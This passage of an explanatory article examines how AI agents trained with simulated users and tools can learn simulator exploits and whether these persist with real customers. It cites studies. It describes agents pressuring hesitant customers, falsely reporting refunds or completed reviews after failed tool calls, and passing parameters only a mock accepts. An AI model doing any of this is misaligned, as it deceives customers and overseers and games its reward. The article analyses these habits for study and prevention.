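# Whether simulator-exploiting behaviors persist when agents meet real users and services

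## How an agent learns habits that only a simulator rewards

An AI agent is a language model or dialogue system that works on a task over several steps by talking to a user, calling software tools, or both. A shop's customer-service agent, for example, looks up an order, asks which item the customer wants to return, and then issues the refund. Developers improve these agents through practice, much of it in simulation. A user simulator, now usually another language model, plays the customer. A tool simulator replaces the shop's real order system and returns made-up responses. Both imitate reality imperfectly, and an agent that practises long enough can pick up habits that are rewarded only because of those imperfections. Some of these habits may persist once the agent serves real customers.

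### Training on simulated conversations

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formal version for dialogue. At each step t, the agent observes a state (in effect, the conversation and tool results so far) and takes an action (a message or a tool call). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward rₜ. The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. In a language model, the weights (billions of adjustable numbers) determine that rule. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The customer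 and the tools are part of the environment, and the formula is the same whether the customer is a person or a program simulating one.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this loop in *LOGIGEN* to train agents on tasks such as booking business trips under company rules, with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. The agent attempted each task eight times. Each attempt, a whole conversation with all its tool calls, is called a rollout. In the basic version of their reward, a program compares the database at the end of the rollout with the one a correct solution would leave, and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about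 +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The weight update makes the agent more likely to produce the text of the successful rollouts and less likely to produce that of the failed ones.

The plain form of this algorithm gives every turn of a rollout the same credit, so a sensible question and a lucky trick in the same successful conversation both become more probable. If the trick works in most conversations with that simulator, training will keep reinforcing it. Zeng and colleagues' version adds a penalty for individual steps that damage the database.

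Rewards can come from ratings instead of database checks. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2026 paper on building better simulated users, the assistant's reward is the average rating over the turns of a conversation. Ratings can reward an assistant for the impression it makes, which database checks mostly can't do.

Developers usually freeze an agent's weights at release. The agent can still react to what it reads within a conversation, but its interactions with customers don't change the policy itself. Under older plans, such as the one Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) described in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, the agent would start with simulator training and then keep learning from real people. Such an agent might unlearn a bad habit after release, but a frozen one keeps it until its developer notices and retrains it.

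Developers train agents in simulation despite this risk partly because training requires so many conversations. The training run of Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 update steps with a batch of 64, which makes at least 64,000 conversations, or eight times as many if the batch counts tasks rather than rollouts. Hiring people for that would be slow and expensive. Agents also perform badly early in training, and poor conversations drive real users away, as Kwan and colleagues note. For tools, *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents for tool use, describes the engineering work of maintaining real interfaces as the main obstacle and simulation by language models as the dominant approach. Simulation is also safer, because mistakes made while training on a live payment system would involve real money.

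Li and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent can easily learn the loopholes of a simulator built from data and get failed dialogues counted as successes, which makes the learned policy look better than it is.

### Three habits

Suppose a sales agent practises on simulated shoppers who are too obliging. They stay in the conversation, consider every offer and eventually give in. Rollouts in which the agent pushes harder therefore score higher, and the agent learns to push.

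Simulated customers can be more receptive to a sale than real ones. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, took real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, stopped each one at several points, and had a language model write the customer's next message. A second model labelled the real and simulated messages on the same scale. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of the simulated customers were weighing the offer, compared with 45.3% of the real ones. After an attempt to close the sale, 10.7% of the simulated customers resisted, compared with 18.9% of the real ones. In one example, the real customer wrote "Busy", while the simulated one asked about the price. *CustomerSim* (2026), a benchmark of simulated retail shoppers, also found that they often accept recommendations that violate their stated dealbreakers.

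Chen concludes that training against such customers would reward an agent for pressuring them. Chen trained no agent, so this is an inference, and whether it holds depends on the reward. A reward for signs of interest would favor the pushy agent, but a reward for completed purchases might not, because among customers who never paid in reality, the same share (4.3%) appeared on the verge of buying in the simulated and real conversations. Real customers under pressure can also stop answering, which simulated ones rarely do.

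**Reporting success after a tool call that failed or never happened.** Suppose the refund tool returns an error, but the agent writes that the money is on its way. The simulated customer has no bank account to check, so it thanks the agent and ends the conversation. The rater, whether a person or a model, sees a polite exchange that ended well. A rollout in which the agent admits the failure reads worse and scores lower, so the group comparison favors the false report.

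Studies have found both halves of this flaw, in the simulated user and in the rating. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users keep cooperating when an agent makes errors. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) modelled a deliberately faulty simulator on such failures. That simulator approves work with errors or missing parts and asks for the next item. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had language models judge customer-service transcripts. Confident statements of completion raised a transcript's "completed" score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened.

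Advani also counted how often agents made such claims in 9,876 test conversations on a public benchmark, of which the agents failed 1,730. The agent ended by claiming it had done the job in 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% of those in retail tasks. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of things independently. This difference fits the idea that agents are more likely to make false claims when the user can't check them, though Advani notes that one such domain isn't enough to establish the cause. These agents were finished products and the benchmark scored the database, so false claims didn't improve their scores there. The count shows that the behavior is common but provides little evidence about where the agents learned it.

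Outside the simulation, the customer waits for a refund that doesn't arrive, then gets in touch again to complain. The shop has no record of a transaction.

**Passing a parameter that only the mock accepts.** A mock is a stand-in for a real service. An agent booking a train seat might add a setting such as "quiet_coach = yes" to its call, although the service's documentation doesn't list it. A lenient mock ignores the error, or a language model simulating the service confirms a seat in the quiet coach. The task appears complete after one call, so the agent is rewarded and learns to use the invented setting. A real service would either reject the call or, worse, ignore the setting without returning an error and book an ordinary seat.

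Even carefully built mocks differ from the real services. *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of simulated office services for testing agents, checked each mock against recordings from real accounts and logged 65 surprising behaviors of the real interfaces. It still kept a Google Docs mock that serves comments under a Docs address because this was simpler for the agent, although Google serves them through Drive. An agent trained on this mock could learn an address that doesn't work on the real service. Strict checking prevents this kind of mismatch. The tool simulator in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) compares each call with the service's specification and returns a fixed error for unknown parameters before any language model generates a response.

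It is less clear how lenient the language models themselves are. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of them a tool's program code and the exact state of its data, and asked what a given call would do. On the 20 calls that should fail, all seven correctly left the data unchanged. They were also almost always right about successful calls that only read the data. They did much worse on calls that should change the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the new state exactly in 22% of cases with one or two changes and 4% of cases with seven or more. A model with only a written description of the tool has less information, so it may be more likely to accept calls that should fail, but this test did not cover that case. Some setups use a small model for the whole simulation; *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) relies on a free one with 8 billion parameters.

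### Simulator exploits and their lookalikes

All three habits are simulator exploits, which are behaviors that training reinforced because they score well in the simulator for reasons that do not hold in reality. An exploit does not require intent, and an agent can acquire one without representing, in any sense, that its customer is a program.

The definition makes a causal claim about training, which is hard to establish from a transcript. Zeng and colleagues came fairly close with an experiment on what they call user-simulator hacking. They trained the same starting model twice against DeepSeek-V3.2, once with the simulator's randomness set low, so that its replies were predictable, and once with it set high. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner. They then tested both agents with a different model, GPT-4.1, playing the user. On retail tasks, the score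 of the agent trained with the predictable user peaked after some 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 held up. The agent trained with the varied user stayed stable and eventually overtook it. Late in training, the first agent had evidently learned something that worked with DeepSeek-V3.2 but not with GPT-4.1. The published curves do not show what it learned, and the experiment did not test either agent with real customers.

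A drop in performance on its own would have been weaker evidence, because agents also do badly on unfamiliar input. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced about 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's replies with the word "inaudible". On one benchmark, a small agent trained with a fully audible user fell by 12.7 percentage points, but the same model before training fell by 14.7, so the drop is not evidence that training had made the agent dependent on ideal users. On their second benchmark, the trained agent lost more than the untrained one, 10.9 points against 8.3, but three runs of a single configuration there differed by up to 6.1 points, so the gap may be noise. An exploit, by contrast, is something the agent does, so it should be visible as an action in the transcript.

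Some errors were already in the model before simulator training. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve released models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agents failed to open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This looks exactly like the second habit. But the study tested only released versions, and a model could have learned to overclaim from human writing, an earlier training stage or a lenient simulator. To find out whether the simulator taught it, one has to run the same tasks on the checkpoint (the saved weights) from just before simulator training. If the error is equally frequent there, the simulator didn't teach it. If the rate doubled during simulator training, only the increase needs explaining.

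The last lookalike is a harmless quirk of style, such as repeating the order number in every message, which real customers will tolerate. An agent may pick up this habit in training simply because its successful rollouts happened to contain it. One can test for this by removing the repetition from the agent's messages and rerunning the conversations with the simulator. If the score stays the same, the repetition wasn't raising it. By contrast, removing the false refund claim from a transcript should lower a rating-based score.

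### What can happen after release

A simulator exploit persists if it continues in deployment, fades if it becomes rarer there, and spreads if it appears in situations unlike those where the agent learned it. An exploit may fade with ordinary customers while spreading to other work.

| Habit | Persists | Fades | Spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the customer | The agent keeps pushing real customers who decline, about as often as in simulation | It pushes a smaller share of them | It also badgers users in conversations where nothing is for sale |
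| False report of success | Logs show a failed or missing call, then a claim that it worked, at the old rate | Fewer failed calls end in such a claim | An agent trained on refunds claims to have run software tests |
| Invented parameter | The real service keeps receiving the parameter | The agent drops it after the first error message | The agent invents parameters for services it never practised on |

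A behavior persists if the agent keeps doing it, whether or not it still works. An agent that is no longer being trained can keep pressuring customers for months while losing sales, because the lost sales don't update its weights.

Fading is easier to misread. If the agent's weights are frozen, a lower rate must come from what it now encounters, not from unlearning. The agent may be reading an error message and correcting itself, or the trigger, the kind of situation in which the habit appears, may have become less common. Suppose an agent presses 40% of the customers who hesitate. If half of the simulated customers hesitate, it presses 20% of all customers; if only a tenth of real customers do, it presses 4%. The agent still presses 40% of hesitant customers, so a sales campaign that attracts more of them would raise the overall rate again. Measuring a fade therefore requires both the rate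 over all conversations and the rate over conversations that contain the trigger.

The comparison with the earlier checkpoint matters even more for spread, because language models make odd mistakes in new situations anyway. If a model invents a parameter when calling an unfamiliar service, that is evidence of spread only if it did so less often before it trained with the mock.

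## Predicting which habits can survive deployment

Developers can partly predict whether a habit will persist before they test the agent with users. A habit forms only if training favors it. After release, how often it appears depends on how often its trigger occurs and on what the agent sees when the habit fails.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a refund agent, each with a true success rate of 0.60, and tests each in about 100 simulated conversations. The random error in each measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's expected score is 0.60 + 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.68. Picking the highest score introduces this upward bias, even though each estimate is unbiased.

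In general, let J(π) be the true score of policy π and Ĵ(π) an unbiased estimate of it. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the policy that is truly best, so on average

E[max Ĵ(π)] ≥ max J(π).

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the difference between the two sides the simulation optimization bias. In their paper, the errors come from testing on a limited number of simulator variants. The bias shrinks as the number of variants grows, but increases with the number of candidate agents. With 30 agents instead of ten, the expected excess is about two standard deviations.

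How far the chosen candidate falls short of its estimate also depends on how similar the candidates are. In a correction to their paper on this effect, called the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for a choice among three options. On average, the winner falls short by 0.85 standard deviations if all three are equally good, by 0.54 if neighboring true values lie one standard deviation apart, and by 0.07 if they lie three apart.

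*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, explains that picking the option with the highest estimate can work well even though that estimate is too high. The developer above loses nothing by deploying the winner, but its score in another 100 simulated conversations would, on average, fall back to 0.60.

A simulator exploit is worse, because fresh conversations with the same simulator reproduce the error. Suppose an eleventh agent claims to have issued refunds when it hasn't. It succeeds with 50% of real customers, but the simulated ones believe it, so its expected simulated score is 0.70. More testing in the flawed simulator makes the wrong choice more certain. This agent comes first about two times in three with 100 conversations per agent, and practically every time with 10,000. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme case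 with no noise, in which a model of the wrong shape is used to pick an option whose predicted outcome is excellent and whose actual outcome is zero.

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviors that the simulator scores highly, whether or not those scores are fair. A habit can become an exploit only if it raises the simulated score and the starting model produces it at least occasionally, since training can't reinforce something the agent never tries.

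### How large the gap can be

If a simulator is close enough to reality, simulated and real results can differ only by a limited amount. Consider an agent with a fixed policy in a conversation where the customer or a tool responds H times. The final reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the transcript. Suppose that, after every possible conversation history, the total variation distance between the simulated and real responses is at most ε. This means that the probability of any set of responses differs by at most ε between the simulator and reality.

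One can then pair simulated and real responses so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε at each turn. As long as the transcripts match, the agent is reading the same text and has the same probabilities of acting. After H responses, the two conversations are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use this overlap to sharpen a classic result in reinforcement learning. Only conversations that have diverged can earn different rewards, and the difference is at most 1, so

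|expected simulated reward − expected real reward| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

For 10 turns and ε = 0.02, Hε is 0.20 (the sharper form gives 0.18), so an agent that scores 0.80 in such a simulator will score at least 0.60 in reality. At 50 turns, Hε reaches 1 and no longer limits the real score, while the sharper form still gives 0.64.

Lobel and Parr also show that a policy chosen in the simulator can perform worse than the best available policy by up to twice the bound. With a bound of 0.20, the simulator may score the best policy 0.20 too low and the chosen one 0.20 too high.

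The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, because two replies can differ in wording without changing the outcome. But the bound assumes that the scoring is right. If the rater's score for a transcript can differ from the real result by up to δ, then δ has to be added to the bound, and for a false refund claim δ can be as large as 1. Also, ε may not be small. Chen reports a 30-point difference between simulated and real customers after a sales pitch. If the labels are accurate, this implies a total variation of at least 0.30 at such turns, so four of them are enough to push Hε above 1.

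### Why ordinary conversations are the wrong test

The hardest condition to meet is "after every possible history". Developers usually measure a simulator's fidelity on logs of ordinary conversations, but a trained agent also gets into unusual ones.

A weaker condition is enough for a single policy. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the bound that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator. This average can change a great deal during training. Suppose that in 1% of logged turns the customer has refused twice and the agent has pressed again. The simulated customer is badly wrong in those turns, with a total variation of 0.90, and nearly perfect elsewhere, at 0.01. The average over the logs is about 0.019, slightly better than the 0.02 in the example above.

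Training then teaches the agent to press after a second refusal, because the simulated customer gives in. The simulator has not changed since it passed the fidelity test, but if 20% of the agent's turns now follow this pattern, the average error is about 0.19. Over ten turns the bound is 1.9, which guarantees nothing for a reward between 0 and 1.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this failure simulator exploitation. They point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Their guarantee multiplies the error measured on the data by a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy under consideration visits a situation more often than it appears in the data. In the example, κ is at least 20. If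 the policy reaches situations that the data don't contain, no finite κ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

Simulated users built from prompted language models probably make coverage worse. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the rule that moves the conversation from one state to the next. Role-playing models make that rule nearly deterministic, so the agent practises on a narrow range of the conversations real people would produce.

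Dann and colleagues show that one can find the bad regions by training a second agent whose reward is the simulator's error, and they propose collecting real data wherever that agent goes. On simulated control tasks, their method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The search requires real responses to whatever the second agent tries, which is awkward when the responses come from customers. An easier substitute is to take histories that the trained agent has produced, ask people to write the next reply, and measure the simulator's fidelity on those. This would miss flaws that the agent hasn't found yet, but its present habits depend on the flaws it has already found.

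### The precedent in robotics

Roboticists met these problems first and have worked for decades on what they call the reality gap. A robot controller trained in a physics simulator may rely on a friction value or a motor response that the real machine doesn't have. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers to center a ball on a tilting plate and to balance a pole on a cart. Those trained on one fixed simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial.

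The usual remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's masses, frictions and delays during training so that no single set of values is worth exploiting. In the same experiments, controllers trained this way mostly worked on the real machines without further training. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) uses a small number of real trials to learn where the simulator can be trusted.

Randomization protects against errors that vary across the simulated versions. Muratore and colleagues estimate transferability by assuming that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training ones. If a developer gives simulated customers a hundred personalities but all of them believe a false refund claim, training will still reinforce the claim.

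### A frozen policy and a rare trigger

Since a frozen agent doesn't unlearn a habit, the habit's rate depends on what the agent encounters, as with the hesitant customers earlier. If the habit occurs only when its trigger is present, its frequency in deployment is

P(habit) = P(trigger) × P(habit | trigger).

With several separate triggers, the products add up.

Suppose the refund tool fails in 20% of simulated conversations, and the agent reports success after 30% of those failures. False reports then occur in 6% of conversations, or 6,000 per 100,000. The real payment service fails in only 0.5% of conversations. If the agent still reports success after 30% of failures, false reports fall to 0.15%, or 150 per 100,000. They are forty times rarer, although the agent hasn't improved. On a day when 10% of payment calls fail, the rate rises to 3,000 per 100,000.

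The formula also implies that testers can find the habit more easily by making the refund call fail than by reading random transcripts. A reviewer who reads 500 random transcripts from normal operation would expect to find 0.75 false reports, and has a 47% chance of finding none. A tester who makes the refund call fail in 100 conversations would expect to find about 30.

The same trigger can lead to a habit more or less often in deployment than in simulation, even if the agent's weights are frozen. The weights fix how the agent responds to an exact history, but a trigger such as "a failed call" covers many histories. A real error message may be longer or clearer than the simulated one, and real customers may ask more questions. The rate measured in simulation is therefore only a first guess at the rate in deployment, and testers should make simulated failures resemble real ones.

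### Will reality correct the agent?

A habit that works only in a simulator may persist after it stops working. For it to disappear, the failure has to leave some sign in the conversation, and the agent has to treat that sign as a problem, change what it does, and stick with the change.

Often the agent gets no sign that something went wrong. A customer whose refund never arrives finds out days after the conversation has ended, and one who feels pressured may just close the chat. Software can fail silently too. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that 11 of 15 public research services responded to at least one plausible mistake in a request with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter, and the resulting counts were up to 691 times too large.

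When there is a sign of a problem, its form strongly affects how often agents notice it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty trial. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some apparent detections of wrong values may be due to chance. Asking the agent to check every result made no clear difference in the one pair of models where Kraishan tried it.

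*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast when a model received tool results that never contained the requested value. Under a typical deployment prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for declining.

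An agent that notices a fault may still give a wrong answer. Dip and colleagues tested seven openly available models on counting tasks with silent faults, and 74.0% of the answers were wrong. Attaching a warning to each suspect result lowered this only to 70.1%, although the agents expressed less confidence and many mentioned the warning. Also telling them that they could answer "cannot be determined" lowered it to 18.2%. When the software running the tool calls withheld the suspect value, the rate fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents declined to answer. Agents that were allowed to decline but got no warning were still wrong 73.3% of the time, so they needed both evidence that the result was wrong and an acceptable alternative to giving a number.

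None of these experiments trained a model to ignore tool errors. They show how an agent can respond to a visible error, but an agent whose training rewarded false refund reports may do worse, because its habit is to ignore that kind of message. An agent is more likely to correct the invented train-booking parameter, provided the real service rejects the parameter with a clear error. The agent can then drop it and finish the booking.

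That correction lasts only as long as the conversation, because the error message is part of that conversation's text and the next customer's conversation starts without it. The agent will try the same parameter again, get the same error and correct itself again. The service's logs would show a steady rate of rejected first calls, but few bookings would fail. An agent that keeps notes between conversations could carry the correction over, but its weights would not change, so the habit could return if someone deleted the notes.

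Removing the habit from the policy takes further training, and training on real conversations may not help. If the developer retrains the agent on the ratings customers give at the end of a chat, a customer who has just read that the money is on its way will probably give a high rating, and the update will reinforce the false report. To train against the habit, the developer has to score the conversation after payment records show whether the refund went through.

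## Comparing simulated users with people

A developer can find out what an agent might learn from a simulated user by replacing the simulated user with real people. If the agent, the tasks and the scoring stay the same, any difference in scores larger than chance must come from the change of user.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made this swap in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people and 31 language models playing the user. They used τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging an item, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. The user, normally a language model, gets a description of what the customer wants. The agent gets tools, a database of orders or reservations, and the company's rules. As in Zeng and colleagues' training, the reward is 1 or 0 and depends on the final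 database, but here the agent must also supply any information the task calls for.

Three different people played the customer in each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Each of the 31 models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Afterwards, the participants answered a survey about whether the agent had done the job and how the conversation had felt.

### Scoring the resemblance

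Zhou and colleagues counted some twenty features of the customers' messages, such as length, politeness, expressions of doubt and changes of plan. For each feature, they compared the simulator's value M with the human value H using the Dice score,

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o, for example, expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages and people did so in 7.3% of theirs, so the score is 100 × (2 × 7.3) / (14.6 + 7.3), or about 67. Any simulator that does something twice as often as people gets 67, whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 80% and 40%. A low score can therefore point to a behavior that is too rare to matter much.

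The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the agent's success rates instead. The researchers sort the tasks into groups by difficulty, take the gap between the simulated and human success rates in each group, and average the sizes of the gaps, weighting group b by its share of the tasks:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|.

Suppose 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 40 are hard. With simulated customers, the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones. With people, it succeeds on 80% and 55%. The overall success rate is 70% in both cases because the two errors cancel, but the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

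The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four are average Dice scores for communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth is 100 × (1 − ECE), and the sixth measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, with component scores of 45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3, in that order. Groups of participants compared with one another scored 92.7. Newer models weren't consistently better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

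A single index is of limited use for finding exploits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet its calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people. Picking the lowest of 31 errors makes the match look somewhat closer than it is, but a simulator can evidently produce realistic success rates while behaving quite unlike a person. A simulator could also score well on all six parts of the index and still accept every false refund claim, because none of the features directly measures whether a customer believes such claims or gives in to pressure.

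### How the simulated customers behaved

Most of the simulated customers were wordy and polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained a politeness marker such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's messages. Only 1.0% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29.0% of people's.

Simulated users also gave more information up front. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. Playing the same customer, GPT-4o answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. UserLM-8b, a small model trained specifically to imitate users, averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared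 with 2.6 for people.

When the agent made a mistake, people tended to object, while simulators tended to go along with it. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation, and the participant answered "Wrong reservation" twice. On the same task, GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologized and approved adding three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different route. GPT-4o suggested a change of plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These rates are only indirect evidence about reactions to errors, because the software counted phrases suggesting a change of plan in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

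### Success rates and task difficulty

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, at rates up to 77.8%, and Zhou and colleagues describe these simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent. It succeeded less often with the four models fine-tuned to imitate people than with people themselves, which the researchers attribute to trouble following the task instructions.

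The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulator. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 points. Across repeated runs with the same simulator, the standard deviation was 1 to 4 points.

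They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had chosen these by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picking three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so simulated success on the 18 tasks averages 50%. With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. It succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and in 39.0% on those where it had succeeded three times out of five.

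The 30.8% success rate with people on the hardest tasks does not by itself show that people are easier for the agent than simulated customers, because Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty by the simulated results. The simulated rate on those tasks was 0%, so the human rate could only be equal or higher. Some of the simulated failures were probably bad luck. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so new runs with the same simulated customer would probably have brought some successes too. When the researchers reran the 18 tasks with a less polite simulated customer, 11 moved to a different difficulty level, though with five runs per task, some of those moves may be chance.

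People may also do better on some tasks because the agent actually makes fewer errors when giving them information. In the simulated conversations, the agent left out or garbled requested information 31.4% of the time, compared with 12% to 24% across the human groups.

Selection is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The agent averaged 67.8% over all retail tasks with this simulator, so new simulated runs would, if anything, score above 60%. With only three tasks at each level, the exact sizes of these gaps mean little. The two studies agree that the agent does better on average with simulated customers than with people, which can be true even if it does better with people on some tasks.

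Seshadri and colleagues also found large differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because the study recruited by race and dialect together, it can't separate their effects. The differences between young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria were small and not statistically significant.

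The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The first group's success rate was 50.6%, almost the same as the simulated 50%, so the errors behind its 11.7 points cancel out in the average. A developer who checks a simulator against only one group could also miss flaws that matter for another.

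### Reactions to a bad agent

Training changes how an agent behaves, so a simulator has to react realistically to agents unlike those in its data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a deliberately bad agent. In 4,146 conversations, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with one of two recommenders. One was helpful, while the other misread keywords, dwelt on trivial details and used a degraded search. People reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad one.

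The researchers then built three simulators. The first had only written instructions, the second also saw examples of similar human conversations, and the third was a model fine-tuned on human conversations. In the main test, those human conversations came only from the good recommender. With the bad recommender, the second and third simulators became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The first stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to a Google Research post on *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

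That patience could matter a great deal in training, because an agent isn't penalized for wasting the time of a customer who puts up with anything. Most simulators in use rely on instructions alone. The bad recommender was only unhelpful, though, so the test doesn't show how any of the three would react to an agent that pressured or deceived them.

Even the better simulators were easy to recognize. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A much cruder classifier that used only words and word pairs was 92% accurate, so simulators can usually be identified by their vocabulary, although an agent can rarely exploit a customer's vocabulary.

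Telling a model to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, call this kind of overshoot "Directive Amplification" and report that its extent varies greatly between models.

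Their alternative is to extract 7,275 behavior profiles from logs of real people talking to chatbots. With these profiles, simulated users matched real ones 45.3% of the time across five kinds of behavior, up from 24.2%. Agents' success on τ-bench fell by 3.2% to 3.5% on average. This drop is small compared with the gaps between simulators and people described above, and more than half of the behavior still didn't match.

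### Ratings and rewards

If ratings serve as the reward, an agent can exploit a lenient rater as easily as a lenient customer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that people had rated. GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed. Its overall scores were also higher, by 18% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

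τ-bench's own reward also had little to do with what people thought. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successes, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which accepts only one final state and can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. Later audits also found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench. But some of the 70.6% may instead come from participants who believed a false report, since they saw only some of the agent's tool activity and, like simulated customers, had no account to check. People can't serve as the reference for false reports of success unless they can see what happened in the database.

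Human ratings also depend on who gives them. Meshi and colleagues asked their shoppers how satisfied they were at each turn, then had a language model and other people judge the same turns from the transcript. The shoppers' own reports had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) of about 0.17 with the model's judgments and about 0.16 with the other people's. The model and the other people agreed with each other much better, at 0.58. So a developer who validates an automatic rater against hired annotators may find good agreement and still be rewarding something other than customer satisfaction.

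### When a simulator is good enough to rank agents

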